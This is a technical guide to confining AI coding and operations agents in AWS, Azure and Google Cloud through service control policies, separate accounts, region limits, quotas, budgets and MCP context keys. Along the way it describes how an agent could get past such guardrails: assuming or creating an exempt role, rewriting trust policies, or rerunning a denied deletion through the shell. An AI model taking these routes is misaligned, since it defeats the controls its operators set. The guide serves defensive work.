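If the administrator adds this condition to the ProtectProductionData statement, the statement applies to everyone except the ProdPipeline role. ProtectAuditTrail has no such condition, so even ProdPipeline cannot switch off logging.

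AWS uses the same method in its own controls. Control Tower, its service for setting up and governing many accounts, supplies ready-made SCPs that customers can turn on. The example SCP in AWS's *Elective controls with preventive behavior* always exempts a role called AWSControlTowerExecution, and customers can add other exempt principals.

This kind of exception makes the guardrail depend on credentials again. Any person, script or agent that obtains the exempt role can do everything the statement forbids to others. An agent with a different administrator role may be able to assume ProdPipeline if ProdPipeline's trust policy, which lists who may use the role, accepts any principal in the account that has permission to assume roles. If the trust policy is stricter, the agent could try to rewrite it.

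AWS's *General examples* (2025) includes an SCP that blocks such changes by denying ten actions on a protected role, including editing its permissions, boundary and trust policy. It can optionally exempt another administrator role. However, it doesn't deny `iam:CreateRole`. The asterisk in the exemption above matches the name ProdPipeline in any account, so if a production account doesn't have that role yet, an agent with AdministratorAccess could create it, choose its trust policy and use it. The central team should either create the role in every account or deny its creation.

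Denying creation of the AWSControlTowerExecution role can make the role hard to restore if someone deletes it by mistake. In *AWSControlTowerExecution recreation catch22*, a question on AWS's re:Post forum, Kyle R described needing to re-create the role in one account while a service control policy (SCP) blocked it. A respondent advised using the management account to detach the SCP from the affected account, then re-creating the role in that account and reattaching the SCP.

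The agent might also have a cloud service run code under the exempt role, if the role's trust policy lets that service assume it. A separate deny on `iam:PassRole` for ProdPipeline prevents principals in the account from passing the role to a service.

### Time-limited changes

The forum answer describes a temporary exception. An administrator lifts a rule, someone does the work, and the administrator restores the rule. This leaves no tag or role that an agent could misuse later, but the central team has to be available and remember to restore the rule.

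A condition can restore the rule automatically. AWS's global context keys work in SCPs if the request includes them, according to AWS, and a sample request from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes the current time. An administrator who wants to permit a clean-up until 18:00 UTC on 20 October could add this condition to the deny:

```json
"Condition": {
  "DateGreaterThan": {
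    "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-20T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Before that time the condition is false and the deny has no effect. Afterwards it applies again without further action.

In the meantime, the rule is off for everybody. If the SCP covers the Production unit, every agent and engineer with a broad role can delete data in every account in the unit, including people who know nothing about the clean-up. Detaching the whole SCP is worse, because it also removes unrelated rules, such as the one that protects logging. Keeping rules on different subjects in separate SCPs reduces this risk, and the limit of ten SCPs leaves room to do so.

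An administrator can limit the exception to one role with two statements. One denies the action to everyone except that role, and the other denies it to everyone, including that role, after the deadline. A single statement with both conditions would not work, because AWS applies a statement only if all its conditions are true. Before the deadline it would deny the action to nobody, and afterwards the role would still be exempt.

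AWS's *Procedural OUs* suggests moving an account that needs a lasting exception to a separate Exceptions organizational unit (OU). Administrators usually attach SCPs to individual accounts there, and account owners should expect closer monitoring. AWS says this OU should contain very few accounts, if any. If several accounts need the same exception, AWS advises reviewing the general policy or giving them an OU with its own rules.

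### When a deny breaks legitimate work

Infrastructure tools delete resources as part of their normal work. When CloudFormation replaces a database under the production SCP, it can create the new one and redirect applications to it, but AWS refuses the request to delete the old one. The data survive, and the company keeps paying for the unused database until someone intervenes. A team that replaces resources every day will soon ask for the SCP to be removed or for a broad exemption. AWS's guide also warns that developers who don't know about a rule waste time trying to find out why their requests fail.

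The objection is a good reason not to deny every deletion everywhere. One AWS example denies stopping or terminating servers in an account that runs a database on fixed servers, where losing one could mean losing data. Another denies deleting S3 files, but only as a temporary measure during a security incident. Applications routinely delete files and database records, so a permanent ban across production would break many of them. A ban on deleting old versions and backups interferes with much less.

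A narrower condition can sometimes replace a complete ban. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a context key that can enforce a minimum waiting period before an encryption key is deleted. A company could let engineers schedule deletions but refuse any waiting period shorter than 30 days, which gives others a month to notice and cancel.

A separate pipeline role lets infrastructure tools perform operations that remain on the list without letting every operations agent do the same. The agent proposes a change to a template, a reviewer approves it, and the pipeline applies it under the ProdPipeline role. CloudFormation can preview the change in a change set, which marks the resources it expects to replace, so the reviewer can check whether they include a database. A sample SCP from AWS supports this by denying changes to selected CloudFormation stacks (groups of resources it manages together)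 to everyone except an infrastructure automation role.

The exemption must name the role that sends the deletion request. CloudFormation can use the caller's permissions or a role assigned to it, and some deployments across many accounts use roles that AWS creates. If an administrator exempts a shared role, the deny no longer applies to any template deployed through it. A separate deployment role also adds no independent check if the agent can merge its own changes or edit the pipeline.

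Teams can also tell CloudFormation to keep the old database when an update replaces it. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes the template setting, which retains the old resource or, for some types, backs it up. If CloudFormation retains the resource, it does not request a deletion, so there is no deletion for the SCP to deny. The setting reduces conflicts with the SCP but cannot replace it, because an agent that can edit the template can remove the setting.

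Development accounts need fewer of these rules because engineers and agents there routinely create and delete databases, often with test data that nobody needs to recover. A central team can attach ProtectProductionData only to the Production unit and apply the rule against disabling logs to the whole organization. AWS describes a sandbox unit that has fewer restrictions but may have limited connections to the company's data center. Relaxing the rules works only if the development data are disposable, because deleting the only copy of a customer's records does the same damage in a test account as in production.

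## How do separate accounts, region limits and quotas confine an agent?

A separate account limits the damage even from operations that a deny list misses, because an agent can't delete resources outside its account. Region limits and quotas restrict where the agent can work and how much it can create.

### Why an account is a stronger limit than a role

By default, a principal in one AWS account has no access to resources in another. According to *AWS LEGO*, a post from the cloud security firm Securosis, some early AWS users therefore adopted accounts as security boundaries to limit the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from an attack can spread.

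If an engineer forgets something while setting up a separate account, the agent usually has too little access, and the engineer finds out when the work stops. By contrast, a role that is too broad immediately gives the agent extra permissions, which people may not notice until the agent uses them.

Even an agent with AdministratorAccess in a test account can access a bucket in the production account only if a policy in the production account allows it. The agent cannot write that policy from the test account. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating workloads by account as high.

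StackGuardian (2026), a cloud automation vendor, warns that Azure resource groups isolate less than separate subscriptions do. Subscriptions and projects in turn isolate less than AWS accounts in one respect, because roles on Azure and Google Cloud pass down the hierarchy, while each AWS role belongs to one account. An agent with the Owner role on an Azure management group has it in every subscription below, and a role on a Google Cloud folder applies to every project inside. An organization that isolates agents by subscription or project therefore has to check which roles the agents hold at higher levels.

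### Setting up sandbox accounts

AWS's *Sandbox OU (Experimental)* describes a common arrangement for engineers who want to experiment. A company can adapt it for agents:

1. The central team creates an organizational unit for sandbox accounts and attaches SCPs to it.
2. It gives each engineer or small team an account. For agents, it could use one account per agent or even per task.
3. It keeps the accounts off the company's internal network and forbids non-public data in them.
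4. It sets a spending budget for each account.
5. An automated process regularly deletes everything in the accounts.

Users of a sandbox account typically have administrator-like access to most AWS services, and possibly to the internet. An agent with the same access can create roles and delete databases freely, since nothing in the account needs to be kept.

Agents that share an account can delete each other's work, so giving an agent a separate account for a single task confines any damage to that task. AWS says that individual accounts make it easier to identify who owns a resource and to report costs, but that shared accounts are simpler to monitor and manage.

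AWS's ban on non-public data in sandbox accounts usually covers proprietary source code, which most coding agents need. For work that involves a company's own code and internal services, AWS recommends separate development accounts. Much of a coding agent's daily work therefore belongs in a development account, with sandboxes reserved for open-ended experiments.

Lilly Tech Systems, a training provider, recommends giving agents a sandbox account that holds no production data, is reset weekly and has no SCPs, except perhaps one against privilege escalation. This is probably too permissive, because without other SCPs an agent with administrator access could share the account's resources with outsiders or remove the account from the organization.

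### Temporary accounts with Innovation Sandbox

AWS's Innovation Sandbox software manages temporary accounts. According to AWS's *Create temporary sandbox environments with configurable security and spend monitoring controls* (2025), it recycles a company's existing accounts and does not create or close any. AWS estimates it costs about USD 65 a month to run.

AWS's *Account lifecycle* describes how an account moves between organizational units as its status changes. An administrator hands an existing account over to the software, which deletes everything in the account. The account then stays in a pool until someone requests it. Once the request is approved, the user gets a lease, which is temporary use of the account with an optional budget and time limit.

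The software monitors cost and time. If the account reaches a threshold that a manager has set, the software can freeze it, which removes the user's access but lets administrators inspect the contents. At the end of the lease, the software deletes the account's resources and returns the account to the pool. If it fails to delete something, it quarantines the account until an administrator fixes the problem.

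Freezing an account does not necessarily stop an agent. AWS's *Manager Guide* warns that resources can keep running in a frozen account and that the customer still pays for them. An agent that uses the developer's access should lose that access, but one that runs on a server inside the account could continue to act through its execution role. To stop that agent, an administrator must shut down the server or start the clean-up.

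### Two deployments

A large European telecommunications provider used Innovation Sandbox for a five-day hackathon in September 2025. AWS, which helped build the system, reports that the team created 246 accounts in under four hours for 213 participants. Participants lost access after 14 days, and the software deleted the resources after 21 days unless someone chose to preserve them. AWS reports no security incidents or policy violations.

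AWS also says that 89 percent of accounts stayed within a USD 100 budget and that total infrastructure costs were below USD 2,000. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if 11 percent of 246 accounts exceeded USD 100, those 27 accounts alone would have cost more than USD 2,700. AWS may have counted only the accounts that people used, or may have left the accounts' usage out of the infrastructure total. Either way, some accounts exceeded the budget even though the team had configured alerts at USD 50 and USD 100.

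The hackathon departed from AWS's general guidance by letting participants use internal data and by moving promising projects, with all their resources, to permanent accounts. AWS advises companies not to promote sandbox accounts to other uses. Following that advice is safer with agents, because an agent with administrator access may have left behind unneeded roles, access keys or public storage. A team can instead rebuild the project from a reviewed template in a new account.

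The UK government gives public sector organizations shorter leases. NDX's *Empty AWS Sandbox*, a page on its National Digital Exchange, offers an account for 24 hours with a budget of USD 50 and automatic deletion when either runs out. CDDO's *Service Control Policies* (2026), from the government's Central Digital and Data Office, lists 19 SCPs in the organization behind it. Some of them apply only while an account has a particular status:

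- While an account waits in the pool or in quarantine, an SCP denies every action to everyone except a few central roles.
- While someone is using the account, other SCPs limit expensive services and the size of servers, disks and databases.
- During clean-up, those two sets of restrictions do not apply, and central roles delete the resources.

Another SCP allows only about 140 services, chosen because aws-nuke, a tool that deletes the contents of an account, can clean them up. Otherwise, an agent could create something the tool cannot delete, and the next user would inherit it.

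Both organizations showed that a central team can hand out and recycle isolated accounts at scale, but they gave the accounts to people, so their experience does not show how well such accounts contain an agent. Leases can be even shorter for training. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Free Sandbox Environments for Workshops* (August 2026) described free AWS accounts that last eight hours and are ready within 15 minutes.

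### What crosses the boundary

Most companies connect some of their accounts, and each connection gives an agent a possible way out.

A cross-account role is a role in one account that principals in another can assume. If a production role's trust policy allows the whole test account, any principal there with permission to assume roles can assume it. Naming a single role in the test account is safer, but it does not stop an agent with AdministratorAccess there. The agent can rewrite the named role's trust policy, assume that role and then assume the production role.

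Central administration also depends on roles that have access to many accounts. The UK deployment exempts several of them from its restrictions, including AWSControlTowerExecution, so that automated tools can prepare and clean the accounts. A separate SCP stops users from changing the sandbox system's roles. An agent should never run in a central account where it could assume these roles.

Network connections can also provide a route between accounts. Two private networks can connect directly (peering), through a central hub called Transit Gateway, or through PrivateLink, which gives private access to a particular service. Traffic on these connections can reach a database without an IAM check, so the database's own password and firewall rules may be its only protection. AWS suggests setting up alerts for new connections of this kind. The UK deployment blocks peering and stops users from sharing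 resources with other accounts.

Shared secrets can make separate accounts useless. If the test and production databases have the same password, an agent in the test account already has the production password and needs only a network route to the production database. A developer's laptop may also store credentials for several accounts in one file. An agent on that laptop can switch from the test credentials to the production ones, and AWS will treat it as a legitimate principal in production.

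A central deployment pipeline is designed to carry changes across the account boundary, and it uses its own production role to apply an agent's template edits. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* says one agent can open dozens of pull requests (proposed code changes) in an afternoon. It recommends automated security scans that can stop the pipeline, with human approval both after the scans and before production deployment. It warns that reviewers can miss problems and may approve by reflex if they have to check every change. SCPs on the production account still limit the pipeline unless its role is exempt.

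### One broad role in two arrangements

AWS's *Provision sandbox accounts with budget limits to reduce costs* warns that experiments in a shared development account can affect resources later promoted to production. The risk is greater if production is already in the same account.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to delete old test databases, and the agent mistakes `orders-main`, the production database, for one of them. The agent has AdministratorAccess, and no SCP denies deletion. If the test and production databases are in the same account, the agent finds `orders-main` when it lists the databases and deletes it.

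If production is in a separate account, the list contains only test databases. Even if the agent knows the name `orders-main`, its deletion request refers to a database of that name in the test account. AWS finds none and returns an error. The same role has different effects elsewhere too:

| What the agent tries | Shared account | Separate test account |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the production database | Succeeds | Fails, because the database is not in the account |
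| Deleting files from a production bucket | Succeeds | Fails unless the production account has granted access |
| Rewriting a production application's role | Succeeds | Fails, because the role is not in the account |
| Starting servers up to the quota | Production may be unable to start new servers | Only test work runs out of capacity |
| Logging in to the production database with a password found in code | Succeeds if the network permits it | Succeeds if a connection between the networks permits it |
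| Assuming a production role that trusts the test account | Not needed | Succeeds, with that role's permissions |
| Changing production through the pipeline | Succeeds if the change passes the pipeline's checks | Same result |

Separate accounts prevent the original mistake without any rule about databases. They don't affect the pipeline, and they prevent the login only if the company also separates the networks or passwords.

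### Region limits

A region limit refuses requests to regions that a company doesn't use. Without one, an agent with an administrator role can start servers in a region that nobody monitors. On AWS, the context key `aws:RequestedRegion` contains the region to which the caller sent the request. This SCP statement confines accounts to Frankfurt, with exceptions for some global services:

```json
{
  "Sid": "DenyOtherRegions",
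  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": [
    "iam:*",
    "organizations:*",
    "cloudfront:*",
    "route53:*",
    "sts:*",
    "support:*"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-central-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition is true for every region except `eu-central-1` (Frankfurt), so AWS refuses requests to other regions unless they are for a service listed under `NotAction`.

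Global services need the exemption because they do not run separately in each region. AWS handles requests to IAM, CloudFront (content delivery) and Route 53 (internet domain names) mainly through `us-east-1` in Virginia. So when an administrator in Frankfurt creates an IAM role, the requested region is `us-east-1`, and the SCP would block the request without the exemption.

The list above is too short for most companies. AWS has a limited-release service that manages a customer's SCPs, and it uses several statements to restrict regions. One blocks all but a few regions, including the customer's chosen region, `us-east-1` and `us-west-2`. Others block most actions in `us-east-1` and `us-west-2`, but exempt services that need those regions. The exemption list for `us-east-1` can have more than 100 entries.

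AWS's policy also exempts calls to AI models on Bedrock in all regions. The UK deployment, which allows two US regions, has a similar exception. Bedrock can send a model request to another region for processing, so a strict region limit may break an application that uses Bedrock.

Every exemption from a region limit leaves something an agent can still do. If a customer of the limited-release service activates advanced features, AWS exempts all encryption key actions in `us-east-1`, so the region limit no longer prevents someone from scheduling a key for deletion there. An agent can also cause damage worldwide through a global service without sending a request to a forbidden region. For example, deleting the wrong Route 53 records can make a website unreachable.

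However, a region limit can protect backups. If a company keeps copies in a second region and denies ordinary roles all access to it, an agent can delete the original database but not the copies. The company has to exempt the role that creates the copies and prevent agents from using that role.

On Azure, administrators can assign a built-in Azure Policy definition, Allowed locations, that blocks the creation of resources outside the listed regions. It exempts resources whose location is "global", and a separate definition covers the location of resource groups. Google Cloud has an organization policy constraint, `gcp.resourceLocations`, that limits the locations of new resources in supported services.

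The AWS condition can block an agent from reading, changing or deleting resources in another region, as well as from creating them, but the Azure and Google Cloud policies do not stop it from deleting existing resources in a forbidden region. To prevent that, an administrator needs each platform's deletion controls, such as denyAction on Azure or an IAM deny policy on Google Cloud.

### Quotas and size limits

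A quota limits how much of a resource, such as servers or processors, an account can use. When an agent asks for more, AWS refuses the request. Most AWS quotas apply separately to each account and region, so limiting the regions an account can use also reduces its total. If an account can run 32 virtual processors in each of 15 regions, an agent can start 480 of them, but only 32 if the account is limited to one region.

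AWS sets default quotas without knowing what a particular agent needs, so they may be far too high. An agent with an administrator role can also request an increase. AWS can now monitor some quotas and request increases automatically, according to *AWS News You Can Actually Use In 2026*, a post from the cloud consultancy FivexL. This helps a growing application but defeats a quota meant to confine an agent. An administrator can leave the feature off in agent accounts and use an SCP to deny `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`.

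SCPs can limit the size of individual resources more precisely. The UK deployment allows only certain small and medium servers, refuses disks larger than 500 GB, and limits each auto-scaling group to ten servers. AWS checks each request on its own, so these rules do not limit the total an agent can create. An agent could create 20 groups of ten servers each, unless a quota prevents it.

### Budget controls and their delays

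A quota counts resources when the agent requests them. Ordinary budgets use cost data that arrive later. Innovation Sandbox checks budgets every hour, but the cost data refresh only at least once every 24 hours, so the software may not react for about 25 hours. The extra spending in that time is roughly:

extra spending = number of servers × hourly price × delay in hours

If an agent starts 100 servers that cost USD 1 an hour each, the account can spend USD 2,500 before the software reacts, even if its budget is USD 50. A quota of ten servers would reduce this to USD 250. Quotas and budgets work best together, since a quota limits how fast the agent can spend and a budget eventually stops the spending.

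AWS Budgets, AWS's general budgeting service, can respond when spending reaches a limit, either automatically or after someone approves. According to AWS, it can apply an IAM policy or an SCP, or act on running servers and databases. It can also respond earlier, based on a spending forecast. However, a sudden burst of activity can exceed a forecast based on earlier, slower spending.

In AWS's limited-release service, the SCPs that stop new resources from launching near a spend limit are optional. AWS applies them about seven days before the project would reach the limit. Resources already running stay on unless the project reaches the limit, when AWS pauses them. The project owner can raise the limit at any time.

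The SCPs that AWS applies near the limit also block restoring a database from a snapshot. If an agent overspends and then deletes a database, the team may have to raise the limit before it can recover the data. Innovation Sandbox goes further and deletes the account's resources when spending reaches the maximum budget, which is reasonable in a sandbox but would be disastrous in production.

Some services enforce spending limits before costs arise. Amazon Braket, AWS's quantum computing service, rejects a task that would exceed the remaining budget (AWS, *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units*, 2025). Amazon Quick, its AI service for workplaces, can limit each user's consumption, including agent hours (AWS, *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits*, 2026).

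Other limits cover the cost of running the agent itself. Ramakrishnan's *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it* explains how teams can use AWS's quota console to cap what they spend on Kiro beyond their plan. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, companies can also set budgets for AI models in Amazon Bedrock Gateway and block further requests once spending exceeds them. These caps may stop the agent, but they do not limit the cost of servers it has already started.

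| Control | Effect | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Region or size limit in an SCP | Refuses the request | Immediately |
| Service quota | Refuses requests above the quota | Immediately |
| Braket spending limit | Refuses a task that exceeds the remaining budget | Before AWS creates the task |
| Budget alert | Sends a message | After cost data arrive, or when a forecast reaches the threshold |
| AWS Budgets action | Applies a policy or acts on running resources | After a threshold, and after approval if required |
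| Innovation Sandbox threshold | Alerts, freezes the account or deletes its contents | After cost data arrive and the hourly check runs |
| AWS spend limit | Blocks new resources, then pauses the project | About seven days before the forecast limit, then at the limit |

Azure and Google Cloud also refuse requests that exceed a quota, usually set for the subscription or project. Their standard budgets send alerts but do not stop spending by themselves. A customer can connect an alert to an automated response, such as a program that shuts down servers, but the response depends on delayed cost data.

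### What separation costs

Every account needs an owner, a budget, security settings and a way to sign in. AWS limits the number of accounts in an organization, so a company that wants more than several thousand sandboxes may have to recycle them or create a second organization. Giving each task its own account is therefore practical only if the company automates clean-up, and someone still has to deal with the accounts where it fails.

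The rules also take work to maintain. CDDO found that two tools managed SCPs in the UK organization and that their region and network restrictions might overlap. It recommended documenting which team owns which policies, testing their combined effect and considering whether to manage the sandbox policies with a single tool.

Test environments can also differ too much from production. A change that an agent develops in a sandbox with few restrictions may fail in production because an SCP denies one of its steps. AWS recommends largely the same guardrails in test and production accounts so that teams find such problems early. A company can let agents experiment in a sandbox, then require their changes to pass in a test account with production's restrictions.

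Some agents need production access. An operations agent cannot investigate a failure from a sandbox if the cause is live traffic or a setting that exists only in production. The safest option is often to copy logs and measurements to another account and let the agent read them there. If that isn't enough, a cross-account role can give the agent read access to selected production resources. The agent cannot use this role to delete anything, but it could still reveal confidential data that it reads.

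An agent can test a database repair on a copy of production data without changing the original. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports a preview of database branching in Aurora, AWS's own database system, which gives agents isolated versions of a production database. AWS can mask sensitive data in these branches. A branch does not reproduce everything around the database, such as customer traffic and connections to other services. Someone still has to apply the repair to production, and can do so through the reviewed pipeline without giving the agent write access.

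## Can a guardrail treat an agent's request differently from a person's?

A company may want to let an engineer delete a server but refuse the same request from the engineer's agent. If the agent uses the engineer's AWS session, both requests come from the same principal, with the same permissions. A permissions boundary on the role would limit the engineer as much as the agent.

A policy can still distinguish an agent's request from a person's if the two differ in a context key, a fact about a request that policies can test. One key, `aws:UserAgent`, identifies the program that sent the request. AWS warns against using it to block access, because the caller supplies the value and can change it. To identify agents reliably, a policy has to test a key whose value the agent does not control.

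### The MCP context keys

AWS offers such a mark for agents that work through the MCP servers it runs for customers. One of these, the AWS MCP Server, can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026), an AWS post from 2 March, describes two context keys that the servers add to the requests they forward:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any AWS-managed MCP server.
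- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that works with EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service.

The MCP server forwards each request with the user's own credentials. The service that receives it, such as S3, then checks the usual policies, which can test the new condition keys. A coding assistant may connect through AWS's open-source proxy on the developer's machine, but AWS adds the keys on its own side, so the agent cannot forge them.

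Administrators can use the keys in identity-based policies, permissions boundaries and SCPs. For RCPs, AWS advises checking first that the service concerned supports them.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether direct requests include the `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` key. It says the key is false for these requests, but also that AWS includes it only when an MCP server makes the request. A deny rule that tests for `true` works whichever statement is correct. A rule that tests for `false` might never match a person's request, so administrators should avoid it.

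### Denying everything or only deletions

AWS's first example is an SCP that denies every action on every resource when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. If a central team attaches it to the Production unit, agents can't use the managed MCP servers to call AWS services in the unit's accounts, even with AdministratorAccess. Engineers can still use the console and the command line.

The second example denies only the deletion of S3 files and buckets. AWS presents it as an identity-based policy that also allows reading files and listing buckets. The deny makes a difference only if another policy, such as AdministratorAccess, allows the role to delete them, because this policy doesn't.

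A central team could adapt the example as an SCP statement:

```json
{
  "Sid": "DenyDeletionsThroughMCP",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "s3:DeleteObject",
    "s3:DeleteBucket",
    "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "rds:ModifyDBInstance"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": {
      "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition makes it practical to deny operations that people and applications need every day, such as deleting files or modifying databases, because applications rarely send requests through an MCP server and engineers can send theirs directly.

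The keys can also be true for a request that a person wanted. If an engineer tells an assistant to delete a file, AWS refuses the request under this statement, and the engineer has to delete the file directly.

### Older denies that no longer work

Access to the AWS MCP Server used to depend on separate permissions. AWS now says that denying three of them has no effect: `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. An administrator who sees such a deny in a policy may wrongly believe that it keeps agents out of production.

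Allow statements for `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` have no effect either. A company that kept agents off the server by never granting this permission has therefore lost that protection, even though its policies haven't changed.

AWS's replacement is the first example above, which denies every request that comes through a managed MCP server. It blocks the requests the server forwards to AWS services but not the connection to the server itself, so an agent may still be able to look up AWS documentation there.

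Companies that denied only `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`, so that agents could read but not change anything, need a longer rule to replace that one. They can list the write actions in a conditional deny, or use `NotAction` to deny everything except a list of read actions. Central teams should search their SCPs, permissions boundaries and role policies for `aws-mcp:` to find rules that need replacing.

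The notice covers only the AWS MCP Server. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* still lists separate permissions for using that server, calling its read-only tools and calling its privileged tools. Policies that deny these permissions may still work, but administrators should test them.

Another context key, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, is easy to confuse with the new ones. It marks requests to use an MCP server's own actions, not the requests that the server sends to other services. A policy that uses this key to deny database deletions would therefore not block a deletion made through the server.

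### The EKS example

AWS's third example is meant to let agents manage Kubernetes clusters through the EKS MCP server but not through the general AWS MCP Server. The March version allows all EKS actions through the EKS MCP server and denies all EKS actions under this condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

AWS's `DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP` statement also blocks people who call EKS directly, although its name suggests that it affects only other MCP servers. Their requests do not contain `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a negated condition such as `StringNotEquals` is true when the key is missing, so the deny applies.

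The same behavior protects a database that lacks an `allow-delete` tag. But if a central team attached this policy to the Production unit as an SCP, the deny would stop engineers and deployment pipelines from upgrading or repairing a cluster with direct EKS requests. Changing the operator to `StringNotEqualsIfExists` would not help, because that condition is also true when the key is missing.

AWS's later security guide to agents corrects the example by adding a second condition:

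```json
"Condition": {
  "Bool": {
    "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"
  },
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Both conditions must be true for the deny to apply. A direct request fails the first one, so the deny no longer affects it:

| EKS request | March version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Through the EKS MCP server | Not denied | Not denied |
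| Through the AWS MCP Server | Denied | Denied |
| Directly from an engineer | Denied | Not denied |
| Directly from an agent's command line | Denied | Not denied |

The allow statement in both versions covers only requests through the EKS MCP server, so engineers need another policy to call EKS directly. Neither version limits `kubectl` commands, which go to the cluster's own API server.

### Requests that do not carry the keys

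The last row of the table shows the keys' main limitation. They identify only requests that took a particular route, and an agent may have other routes. Coding assistants such as Kiro and Claude Code can run shell commands, which send requests straight to AWS with the developer's credentials but without the MCP keys. A deny rule that depends on those keys has no effect on these requests.

AWS acknowledges this and tells customers to rely on narrow roles, permissions boundaries and SCPs for direct requests. It also suggests removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that don't need them. Without those tools, a conditional deny can cover all of an agent's access to AWS, but the agent's software has to enforce the tool restriction because IAM cannot.

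MCP servers that customers run themselves do not add the keys either, even if AWS wrote the software.

The keys can also disappear partway through a task. When an agent calls a service through a managed MCP server, the first request carries the keys, but if the service then acts under its own role, its later requests do not. A conditional deny therefore has to cover the request that starts the work as well as any deletion that might follow. If the service keeps using the caller's credentials, a team should test whether the later requests carry the keys.

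AWS's logs can help with such tests. CloudTrail records the MCP server's name in the `invokedBy` field of each request that the server forwards. However, AWS classifies these requests as data events, which a trail captures only if an administrator has turned on data event logging.

### When an unconditional deny is safer

An unconditional deny is safer for operations that cause permanent damage and that people rarely need in production, such as deleting backups or encryption keys. It applies however the request is made, so an agent can't avoid it by switching from an MCP server to the command line.

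It is also safer when an agent has both a shell and the developer's credentials. If a conditional deny stops such an agent from deleting a database through the AWS MCP Server, the agent may treat the refusal as a technical fault and run the equivalent command in the shell, where it will succeed.

A conditional deny is more useful for operations that people or applications perform every day. It can prevent accidents by an agent that normally uses the managed MCP servers, with little inconvenience to engineers. But it doesn't contain an agent that has another way to reach AWS.

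Some operations fall between these cases because a person occasionally needs them but an agent should never perform them. Denying them to every role except one can work, provided that the agent cannot obtain the exempt role.

### Giving each agent its own role

A separate role identifies an agent on every route, as long as the agent uses that role. AWS recommends marking agents' roles with a tag, for instance `Usage` with the value `Agent`. An administrator can then add this condition to a deny:

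```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "aws:PrincipalTag/Usage": "Agent"
  }
}
```

The deny covers requests from the command line as well as those through an MCP server. The role can also have its own permissions boundary, which does not affect engineers.

The condition doesn't match a role that someone forgot to tag, because a positive comparison is false when the key is missing. An administrator could instead deny the operation unless the role has the tag value `Person`. That rule would block untagged roles, but it would also block pipelines and applications until someone exempted them.

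Both designs depend on who controls the tag. This context key can come from a tag on the role or from a tag passed when a session begins, so the central team has to restrict who can set either one.

A company that runs its own MCP server can mark requests with session tags. When the server assumes a role, it can set a tag such as `AccessType` to `AI`, and the company can then write policies that apply different rules to that session. AWS points out that the customer must trust the server's code, because the server sets the tag. AWS adds the mark itself for requests through its managed servers.

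| Mark | Who sets it | Does it cover direct command-line requests? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP context keys | AWS | No |
| Session tag | The company's MCP server | Only if they use the tagged session |
| Tag on the agent's role | An administrator | Yes, if the agent uses that role |

Separate roles are easiest to enforce for agents on a company's servers. On a laptop, an agent with its own role may still be able to use the developer's credentials.

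*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell an engineer's activity from an agent's on the same laptop. When coding agents start other programs, they set environment variables that identify the agent and its current session. The method passes this information to the company's sign-in service, which includes it in an identity token, and a new AWS feature then records it in CloudTrail.

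Steele assumes that agents generally do not try to hide. That assumption is reasonable for working out which agent deleted a bucket, but it is a weaker basis for a deny rule, because a program that doesn't set the variables could look like a person.

AWS announced a more direct approach, IAM for Agents, at its re:Invent conference in late 2026. It gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). inside-it.ch reported that agents could use this identity instead of an employee's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) described the identities as a preview.

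A separate identity also makes it easier to give an agent less access than its user. According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote that an agent should inherit at most the employee's permissions, and that many jobs need fewer.

### Separate identities on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, an administrator can use deny policies and principal access boundary policies to restrict agents by identity. Like a deny based on a tagged AWS role, these limits apply whether a request comes from an MCP server or the command line, but only if the agent uses its own identity.

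Azure's resource locks cannot treat an agent's request differently from a person's, because they apply to everyone. A company can instead give the agent its own identity with a narrower role, which leaves the engineer's permissions unchanged.

A company that uses several clouds has to maintain these identities and rules on each one. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies need to govern their agents as one environment instead of through separate vendor controls, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this problem.

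## Who can change a guardrail, and how is it tested?

A guardrail holds regardless of an agent's credentials only if the agent can't obtain any credential that can edit the guardrail, detach it or switch it off. This condition covers more than the agent's own role, because one credential often leads to another. A central team can check it in four steps:

1. List the credentials the agent starts with, including any on its user's laptop.
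2. Add every role those credentials can assume, every password or key they can read, and every pipeline whose code or settings they can change.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until it stops growing.
4. Check whether anything on the list can change the guardrail.

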